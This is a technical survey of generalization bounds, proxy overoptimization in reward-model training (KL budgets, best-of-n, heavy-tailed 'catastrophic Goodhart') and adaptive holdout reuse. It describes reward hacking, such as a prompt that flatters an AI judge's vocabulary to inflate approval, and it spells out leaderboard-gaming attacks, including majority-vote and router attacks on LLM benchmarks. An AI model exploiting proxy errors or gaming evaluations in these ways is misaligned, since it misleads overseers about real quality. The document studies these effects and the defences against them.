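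They also found the problem in practice, in networks trained on handwritten digits with one example per update. Test error fell as the training set grew, but two published bounds on it rose. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. The proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit deviations in both directions, and it doesn't rule out that such bounds could work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

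A high-capacity search can therefore fit noise, but its result may still predict well, as Sohl-Dickstein's 10,000-parameter model did. Because a small class limits the damage from noise but a large one doesn't guarantee any, capacity gives someone worried about Goodhart's law better grounds for reassurance than for alarm.

### One class under two proxies

These bounds all cover only luck in a finite sample, not systematic errors in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) studies such errors in a model small enough to compute exactly. A policy chooses among five outputs, and the scores have no sampling noise.

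| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi compares three ways of optimizing. A flexible method can move probability freely between outputs, under a KL divergence penalty that gradually weakens. Best-of-n uses up to 4,096 draws. A restricted method, which stands in for editing a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed direction, towards e or towards a, up to a set limit. The base policy's true reward is 0.31.

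| Method | True reward under proxy A | True reward under proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls to 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.10 | Falls to 0 |
| Restricted, at its limit | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A the restriction works because it keeps the policy from concentrating on e. A policy that could move further in the same direction would end up concentrating there. Under proxy B the same class of policies gives a true reward of 0.04, worse than the flexible method's result. Capacity is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

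The amount of selection needed to reach the proxy's error depends on where the error is. With proxy B, one bit is enough because the base policy already produces the worst output half the time. With proxy A, reaching e takes 7.6 bits, and the true reward peaks at about 3 bits.

Wahi proves that enlarging a class can never reduce the largest overestimate it contains. This result compares only the largest overestimates, which a particular search may never find. Distance from the reference policy doesn't reliably predict the largest overestimate either. In another of Wahi's examples, a class that reaches 0.28 nats from the reference policy has a largest overestimate of 0.33, while one that reaches only 0.013 nats has a largest overestimate of 0.40.

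Wahi doesn't offer the five-output model as evidence of how often language models fail, but does report a real case in which a small change had a large effect. A revised prompt that adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23% to 80%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Capacity can still help predict the effect of systematic errors if they vary at random from rule to rule. Suppose many rules are equally good, but each has its own permanent proxy error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even with unlimited data, the best-scoring of 1,000 rules would look about 6.5 points too good, and the best-scoring of a million about 9.7. A smaller class would reduce this excess, as it does with sampling noise. Wahi's errors do not vary at random in this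 way, because they are tied to particular outputs. A smaller class helps against such errors only if it keeps the policy away from the overrated outputs, and a designer can't tell from the size of the class whether it does.

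## Information budgets for optimizing a proxy

Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy, unlike limiting capacity, offers some protection against systematic proxy errors, provided the designer knows how large those errors are on the reference policy's responses. If large errors are rare in those responses, a policy has to move far from the reference to produce them often. The exact bound follows from a short inequality that several well-known bounds on overfitting also use.

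### The entropy inequality

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over the same outcomes, and let $f$ give each outcome a number. Multiplying each probability in $Q$ by $e^f$ and rescaling gives a third distribution, $Q_f = Q e^{f}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}]$. KL divergences are never negative, so

$$0 \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q_f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) - \mathbb{E}_P[f] + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}],$$

and therefore

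$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}].$$

This is the entropy inequality. It bounds an average under $P$, which may be the result of a complicated search, using only an average under $Q$ and the KL divergence between the two. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan showed that the KL divergence is the smallest number for which the inequality holds for every $f$.

Now let $Q$ be the reference policy $\pi_0$, let $P$ be an optimized policy $\pi$ within KL divergence $K$ of it, and let $\xi(y)$ be the proxy error on response $y$. Suppose that under the reference policy the errors, measured from their mean, are sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ (a variance factor of $\sigma^2$). Setting $f = \lambda(\xi - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\xi])$ for some $\lambda > 0$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

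$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\xi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\xi] \;\le\; \frac{K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. So a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from proxy error. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same inequality for the reward itself and notes that a better algorithm cannot exceed this bound.

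The rise in the proxy is the rise in true value plus the gain from error, so the true value rises by at least the proxy's rise minus $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If the proxy has risen by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the policy has improved. If the proxy has not fallen, the true value has fallen by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true values or of each other.

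In Wahi's five-output model, the errors of proxy B lie between −0.05 and 0.90. A quantity confined to a range is sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most half the range's width, so the scale here is at most 0.475. Moving all the probability to the overrated output takes 0.69 nats, which caps the gain from error at 0.56. The actual gain is 0.46.

If the errors are normally distributed, a policy can reach the cap exactly, because shifting the mean of a normal distribution by $m$ gives a KL divergence of $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. For other distributions, it may not be able to. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact gain in reward for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. The gain is $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between that policy and the reference. This agrees with the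 square-root formula for normal rewards but not in general. In the paper's tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. The KL divergence therefore limits how far a policy can exploit a proxy, but it is a poor estimate of how far a particular policy has done so.

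### The same step in bounds on overfitting

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, apply this argument to an analyst who computes many estimates and reports one of them. In their example, the analyst uses data on 1,000 people to search 2,000 genes for the one whose activity correlates best with weight loss. The correlation she reports will tend to be too high. To bound this bias, let $P$ be the actual joint distribution of the estimates and her choice, and let $Q$ be the joint distribution if she chose each gene with the same probability as under $P$ but independently of the estimates. The KL divergence between the two is the mutual information $I$ between the choice and the estimates. If each estimate has sub-Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$, the average bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$.

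A choice among 2,000 genes carries at most $\log 2000 \approx 7.6$ nats of information, so the bias is at most $3.9\sigma$. If Alice picked at random from the top 20, the information would fall to at most 4.6 nats and the bias to at most $3.0\sigma$. If one gene really were far better than the others, she would choose it in almost any sample, so the mutual information would be close to zero. A bound based only on the number of genes would still be $3.9\sigma$.

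Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extend the result to learning algorithms with infinitely many possible outputs. Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples and $W$ the model that the algorithm returns. If the loss on a single example has scale $\sigma$, then

$$\left|\,\text{expected generalization gap}\,\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

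With $N$ rules, the mutual information is at most $\log N$, and right-or-wrong scores have a scale of at most 1/2. The formula therefore gives $\sqrt{\log N/(2n)}$, the same as the finite-class bound. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the two extremes. An algorithm that ignores its data has no mutual information with them and no generalization gap. If a deterministic algorithm computes continuous parameters from continuous data, the mutual information is infinite and the bound is useless.

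PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid mutual information by comparing the result with a fixed starting point. The learner chooses a distribution $Q$ over models (the prior) before seeing the data, and ends with another distribution $P$. Let $g(h)$ be the sample score of model $h$ minus its true score. The entropy inequality with $f = \lambda g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\lambda g}]}{\lambda}.$$

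Because the learner chose $Q$ without the data, the average of $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{\lambda g}]$ over possible samples is at most $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2n)}$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds $1/\delta$ times that amount is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $P$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[g] \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

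With the best $\lambda$, this is about $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)/n}$. The learner has to fix $\lambda$ in advance or accept a small extra term.

Xu and Raginsky show that a learner who minimizes average loss plus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the prior should weight each model by its prior probability times $e^{-\beta \times \text{loss}}$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same solution, with the reference policy in place of the prior, responses in place of models, and reward in place of negative loss.

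### Why a fixed reward model gets no discount

The two settings differ in the sample size $n$. A model's sample score is an average over $n$ examples, so its error has a scale of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and the cap shrinks as data accumulate. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score, with the same error, every time, so repeated scoring does not shrink the cap. With $\sigma = 1$ and a budget of 10 nats, the gain from error could reach 4.5 for a frozen reward model, but only 0.045 for an average over 10,000 fresh examples.

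If the divergence averages $K$ nats per prompt, the cap on the average gain is still $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however many prompts there are.

Averaging several reward models has an effect closer to that of fresh data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the true reward from optimizing the average of $m$ reward models approaches the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$. This requires the models' errors to average out. If every model was trained on ratings from people who prefer long answers, all the models will overrate long answers, and so will their average.

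### What best-of-n can gain from error

For best-of-n, the budget follows from $n$. Give each response a rank $u$, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that the proxy scores no higher. A single draw has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ draws has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

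Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence for best-of-n. Researchers had long treated it as exact. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the $n$ draws are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with long texts.

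The table compares the resulting cap with the average gain when the proxy is pure noise, meaning its scores are independent normal errors unrelated to true value.

| n | KL divergence at most | Cap on the gain from error | Gain if the proxy is pure noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
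| 10,000 | 8.21 nats | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

The cap is less than 10% above the pure-noise gain in every row, so it can't be tightened much without further assumptions about the proxy. For a useful proxy, the cap overstates the error because much of the selection acts on true value. When true values and errors are again independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 0.25, the best of 16 responses gains about 1.98 on the proxy, of which 1.58 is true value and 0.40 is error. The cap on the error is 0.96, so a designer who knew only the proxy's rise and the error scale could be sure of a true gain of at least 1.02.

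### How large a budget the data can support

The error cap takes the proxy as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask instead how much true reward a developer can gain from a limited number of human comparisons. In their model, there is a large set of possible responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards of standard deviation $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, whereas in the error cap it was the scale of the proxy's errors. Each response has a probability $p$ of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and the reference policy doesn't know the rewards either. For any policy that uses these comparisons and stays within an average of $K$ nats of the reference,

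$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first half of the proof applies the entropy inequality again, this time to the true reward of the chosen response. The reference policy's choice does not depend on the rewards, so under that policy the true reward of the chosen response is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy can therefore gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

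The second half counts responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, which are worth the overall mean on average. The policy therefore can't gain more than the expected value of $Z$, the largest above-average reward among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if there are none. On average at most $2pM$ compared responses suit the prompt, so for any $t > 0$

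$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The calculation is the same as for the best of $N$ rules, and it holds for both noisy and exact comparisons.

Data have steeply diminishing returns under this bound. If $p = 0.01$, the data cap is $3.6\sigma$ with 30,000 comparisons, $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000 and $4.7\sigma$ with 3 million.

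Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come reasonably close to the bound. The developer takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and ranks them completely by comparing every pair. The policy then draws a random subset of up to $e^K$ suitable responses from this group and picks the highest-ranked one. As both the budget and the data grow, the gain approaches at least $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. When the data limit the gain more than the budget does, this is eventually within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. But with $p = 0.01$ and 300,000 comparisons, the formula gives $2.0\sigma$, about half the upper bound of $4.2\sigma$.

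They advise letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem supports the first claim but not the warning. The proxy in their construction is a posterior mean, the average true reward of a response given everything the comparisons reveal. For any policy that uses only those comparisons, the expected proxy score therefore equals the expected true reward. Raising $K$ only adds to the optimizer's options, so the expected true reward can level off but not fall. A decline requires a proxy that is worse than a posterior mean, as a trained reward model may well be. Mroueh's account of the decline likewise adds an assumption, that the proxy increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference. Aouad and colleagues also tested how the peak reward depends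 on $M$ in experiments with learned reward models.

The advice is hard to apply directly, partly because nobody can measure $p$, which stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. A developer could still use the rule to adjust a budget that already works, since ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. The other difficulty is that the data cap assumes independent rewards, so comparing some responses gives no information about others. Real reward models do generalize. If clarity were all that mattered, a developer might learn from a few comparisons to prefer clear answers everywhere, and the policy could then gain more than the data cap allows, though still no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

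### When a budget is a guarantee

A KL budget guarantees that the true value won't fall far if the designer knows the error scale, the errors have light tails, and the reference policy is acceptable.

The standard deviation of the errors in a test sample isn't enough to establish the scale. Suppose a proxy is exact except on one kind of response, which the reference policy gives once in a million times and the proxy overrates by 100 points. The standard deviation of the error is 0.1, and a check of several thousand responses would almost certainly find no errors. But a policy that gives such responses 10% of the time is only 1.06 nats from the reference and gains 10 points from error, about 70 times the limit the formula gives with $\sigma = 0.1$. The correct sub-Gaussian scale is about 19, but a designer could calculate it only if they already knew about the rare response.

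No finite scale exists for a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another distribution that has an arbitrarily large mean and is arbitrarily close to the first in KL divergence. They construct it by raising the probability of exceeding some high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean whatever $t$ is, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

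Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. A policy that makes errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time gains about 20 from error and uses 0.08 nats. One that makes errors above 100,000 happen 0.01% of the time gains the same amount but uses only about 0.0013 nats.

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case where the proxy rises without limit while the true value ends up no better than the reference policy's. This result assumes that the true value has light tails. If rare responses can do enormous harm, the same construction applies to the harm, and a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can have an arbitrarily large expected loss.

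Mutual information fails in the same way. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst who usually picks one of $n$ heavy-tailed scores at random, but picks the highest with a probability proportional to $1/\log n$. As $n$ grows, the mutual information stays bounded but the selection bias can grow without limit. To fix this, the paper replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily and is closely related to chi-squared divergence. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed Rényi budget again gives a finite cap.

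Best-of-$n$ is safer than an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy, because it never makes a response more than $n$ times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Its expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times the reference policy's, however heavy the tails of the harm distribution are.

The limited evidence on reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the reward model overrated. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would use about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests measured rewards and not errors, because nobody had the true values needed to measure errors. Light-tailed rewards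 make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them, and other sources of reward may behave differently.

Even with a known scale and light tails, the guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, and Beirami and colleagues note that a reference model's outputs may violate safety rules. A budget of $K$ nats also lets a policy always do something that the reference does with probability $e^{-K}$. OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached 10 nats before the true objective fell, which is enough for a policy to always do something the reference does once in 22,000 responses. At 4.6 nats, a fault in 1% of the reference policy's responses could appear in every response from the new policy.

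## The theory of testing many times on the same data

The bound on the best of $N$ rules requires developers to fix all their models in advance, which they rarely do. They test a model on the holdout, change it based on the score, and test again. This practice is called adaptive reuse. Adaptive data analysis is the theory of how much it can inflate a score and how to limit the inflation.

### Why a holdout loses its guarantee

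For a list of classifiers fixed in advance, uniform convergence keeps every holdout score close to the true accuracy. That guarantee no longer applies once a classifier depends on earlier scores, because those scores depend on the holdout examples. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an extreme case with two queries, each for the average of a bounded quantity over the data. The analyst designs the first query so that the last digits of the answer encode every example in the holdout. The analyst then decodes those examples and uses the second query to ask what fraction of the data matches one of them. The answer is 100% on the holdout and close to zero in the population.

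An honest analyst can run into the same problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated a common procedure on pure noise. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small in either, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can be expected to do better than 50% on new data of this kind. The holdout was no longer a fair test of the classifier because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

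### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where teams submit predicted labels and see how well they match hidden ones. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that match more than half of the hidden labels, and takes a majority vote among them on each example.

Suppose the holdout has $n = 10{,}000$ examples and the attacker submits $k = 1{,}000$ random classifiers. Their scores have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the 500 or so that score above 50% average about 50.4%. The attacker combines these 500 by majority vote. On any one holdout example, about 252 of the 500 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the majority is right with probability $\Phi(2/11.2)$, or about 57%. If the attacker also reverses every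 classifier that scored below 50% and includes all 1,000 in the vote, the score rises to $\Phi\big(\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}\big)$, or about 60%.

| Random classifiers submitted | Best single score | Vote of those above half | Vote of all, with the rest reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 51.3% | 52% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 52.2% | 96% | 99% |

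On fresh data, every classifier and every vote in the table is 50% accurate. The best single score grows with $\sqrt{\log k}$, whereas the vote's advantage at first grows with $\sqrt{k}$. With 100,000 submissions, the attacker has recovered nearly all the hidden labels. Only the final vote depends on earlier answers, so a single adaptive step is enough to cause this much overfitting.

The attacker uses one bit of each answer, whether the score was above or below half, so a thousand answers provide at most 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, about the holdout. Xu and Raginsky's bound then limits the average generalization gap to $\sqrt{693/20{,}000}$, or 18.6 points, and the vote achieves a gap of 10 points. Rounding the scores gives little protection unless it is coarse. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long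 as the rounding error is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one point here.

### Why privacy limits overfitting

The safest defence is to use fresh data for every query. If the analyst knows the number of queries $k$ in advance, they can split the holdout into $k$ parts and use each part once. But answering every query to within $\alpha$ then takes about $k\log k/\alpha^2$ examples in total.

Adding noise to the answers can take far fewer. The theory behind this comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individuals' records. A randomized algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

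$$\Pr[M(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(S')\in O] + \delta.$$

No single example can therefore change the output much. Suppose a private algorithm uses the holdout to choose a classifier, and we replace any one holdout example with a fresh one. The probability that the chosen classifier gets the original example right can fall only slightly, from $p$ to no less than $(p-\delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$. The original example is now new to the algorithm, so the new probability is the classifier's expected accuracy on fresh data. Averaging over all the holdout examples shows that the holdout score exceeds the true accuracy by at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$ in expectation, or about 1 percentage point for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a tiny $\delta$.

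*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) introduced this approach, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) strengthened its central result, a "transfer theorem". Under this theorem, answers that are both private and accurate on the sample are also accurate for the population with high probability.

Privacy suits adaptive reuse for two reasons. Anything an analyst computes from private answers alone is equally private, however cunning the analyst. And privacy degrades slowly, because $k$ answers with parameter $\varepsilon$ have a combined parameter of only about $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. To keep the total near $\alpha$, each answer needs $\varepsilon = \alpha/\sqrt{k}$. One example changes an average by at most $1/n$, so the noise needed is about $1/(n\varepsilon) = \sqrt{k}/(n\alpha)$. This noise must itself be smaller than $\alpha$, which requires

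$$n \gtrsim \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\alpha^2}.$$

The full proofs add logarithmic factors, and *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) removes some of them. According to Smith, no method can improve on $\sqrt{k}$ for every population and every analyst, unless the number of possible examples is limited. Even then, the known methods are far too slow to use in general.

### The reusable holdout

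Dwork and colleagues reduce the cost further by revealing the holdout score only when the analyst needs it. In their algorithm, Thresholdout, the analyst can use the training set freely but can consult the holdout only through the following steps:

1. The analyst submits a query, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm has added noise, it returns the training answer.
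3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget $B$.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

As long as the training answer is roughly right, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. In the majority-vote attack, suppose there is also a training set of 10,000 examples and the threshold is 4 points. Each random classifier's training and holdout scores typically differ by less than a point, so, ignoring noise, the algorithm would return the training scores for all 1,000 classifiers. A majority vote based on them would get about 60% on the training set and 50% on the holdout. This difference exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm would report about 50% and use one unit of the budget.

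The number of examples needed, $n$, is proportional to $\log k$ and, up to smaller factors, to $\sqrt{B}$, where $k$ is the number of queries and $B$ is the number that overfit. The analyst can therefore ask a number of queries exponential in $n$, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than $n^2$. In the pure-noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

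The proven guarantee is much weaker than this performance suggests. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, accuracy to within 10 points and 95% confidence, the 2015 theorem requires about 17 million holdout examples. Splitting the data into 1,000 parts, with a separate part for each query, would take only about 530,000. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings to be used directly, and their experiments used less noise than the proof requires.

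### The Ladder

A competition host needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, uses this. When a submission beats the best published score by more than a margin $\eta$, the host publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, the host repeats the old best score, and the team learns only that its submission did not clearly improve on it.

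The proof works by counting the possible histories of the competition. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times. Recording the time and new score of each improvement takes about $\log_2(k/\eta)$ bits, so the whole history takes about $b = (1/\eta)\log_2(k/\eta)$ bits. There are then at most $2^b$ histories, and a team with a fixed strategy could submit only about $2^b$ different classifiers. The bound for a fixed list then applies to all of them at once. The sampling error is about $\sqrt{\log(k/\eta)/(\eta n)}$, and the margin adds an error of $\eta$. These errors are equal when $\eta$ is about $((\log k)/n)^{1/3}$, so an accuracy of $\alpha$ requires about $(\log k)/\alpha^3$ examples.

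The majority-vote attack gains little against the Ladder because, on average, only about seven of 1,000 random classifiers set a record by beating every earlier one. If the host revealed only which ones did, the answers would carry about 43 bits instead of 1,000, and the limit on the average generalization gap would fall from 18.6 points to 3.9. Researchers have since tried such one-bit feedback with AI agents. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. Even when the attacker voted only with record-setting submissions, the published score was no more inflated than the best score among $k$ random submissions would be. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed.

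*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that causes a large bias in the original Ladder. It also introduces the Shaky Ladder, a noisy version that resists the attack. For $k$ queries and an accuracy of $\alpha$, the methods need the following numbers of examples, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Method | What the analyst learns | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
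| Plain holdout, queries fixed in advance | Every score | $\log k/\alpha^2$ |
| Plain holdout, adaptive queries | Every score | At least $k/\alpha^2$ |
| Fresh part of the data for each query | Every score | $k\log k/\alpha^2$ |
| Noise on every answer | Every score | $\sqrt{k}/\alpha^2$ |
| Thresholdout | Every score, until $B$ queries have overfitted | $\sqrt{B}\log k/\alpha^2$ |
| Ladder | The best score so far | $\log k/\alpha^3$ |
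| Shaky Ladder | The best score so far | $(\log k)^{1.5}/\alpha^{2.5}$ |

For a million queries, $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000 and $\log k$ is about 14. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best in effect simulate the Ladder. This may help explain why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

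The Ladder's guarantee depends on having only one best score to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant holds $M$ accounts, each with its own best score to beat, the Ladder needs about $M$ times as many examples.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

Many benchmarks now report scores on several tasks, and users who weigh the tasks differently will disagree about which model is best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study a leaderboard with $d$ criteria. In each round, a developer submits a model, a user chooses a weighting of the criteria, and the leaderboard publishes the best score so far under that weighting. For a fixed, sufficiently small error and failure probability, they prove that the number of examples needed in the worst case is of order

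- $\log k$, for any fixed number of criteria
- $\sqrt{k}$, once the number of criteria reaches some constant times $\log k$.

In between, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so a few more criteria can eliminate the Ladder's advantage over adding noise to every answer.

The reason is that many more submissions can set a record. Suppose three models have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria, where lower is better. With equal weights, the second model beats the first, with an average loss of 0.4 against 0.5. With all the weight on the second criterion, the third model beats both others. Allouah and Duchi define *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new one takes the lead, by a given margin, under some permitted weighting. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, frontier capacity is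 at most 11. With $d$ criteria and arbitrary weights, it can grow exponentially in $d$.

The proof of the lower bound uses such a sequence to answer ordinary adaptive queries. For each query, the analyst submits the next model in the sequence, with its losses shifted slightly by an amount that depends on the answer. The shift is small enough that the model still has the best score so far, so the leaderboard has to publish that score, and the analyst can work out the answer from it. A leaderboard that reports best scores accurately can therefore be used to answer $k$ adaptive queries accurately, which takes about $\sqrt{k}$ examples.

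Publishing only the name of an approximately best model does not avoid this problem. The analyst can submit the model alongside one whose loss is known, see which wins, and work out the model's loss from repeated comparisons. Restricting the weightings helps more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the rate under adaptive testing reaches $\sqrt{k}$ only when the number of criteria is of order $k$. Allouah and Duchi also give a defence, the Frontier Ladder, which records a noisy version of a model's scores only if the model clearly improves on the best result under *some* permitted weighting. It achieves the $\log k$ rate when the number of criteria is fixed.

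They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker picks two real models that make different mistakes and builds thousands of "routers", each of which sends every prompt to one of the two models at random. The models' answers are already scored, so the attacker can test a router without running the models again. After up to 32,768 submissions (2,048 for LiveBench), the attacker builds a final router by majority vote among the routers that did well.

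Allouah and Duchi compared scalar and Pareto feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard publishes a router's average score only if it sets a record. With Pareto feedback, it publishes a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. In each trial, they measured the largest difference between the best published average loss and the best average loss on held-out examples, and they reported the 90th percentile over 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused examples but not on the held-out ones.

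| Benchmark | Criteria | Gap with Pareto feedback | Gap with scalar feedback | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

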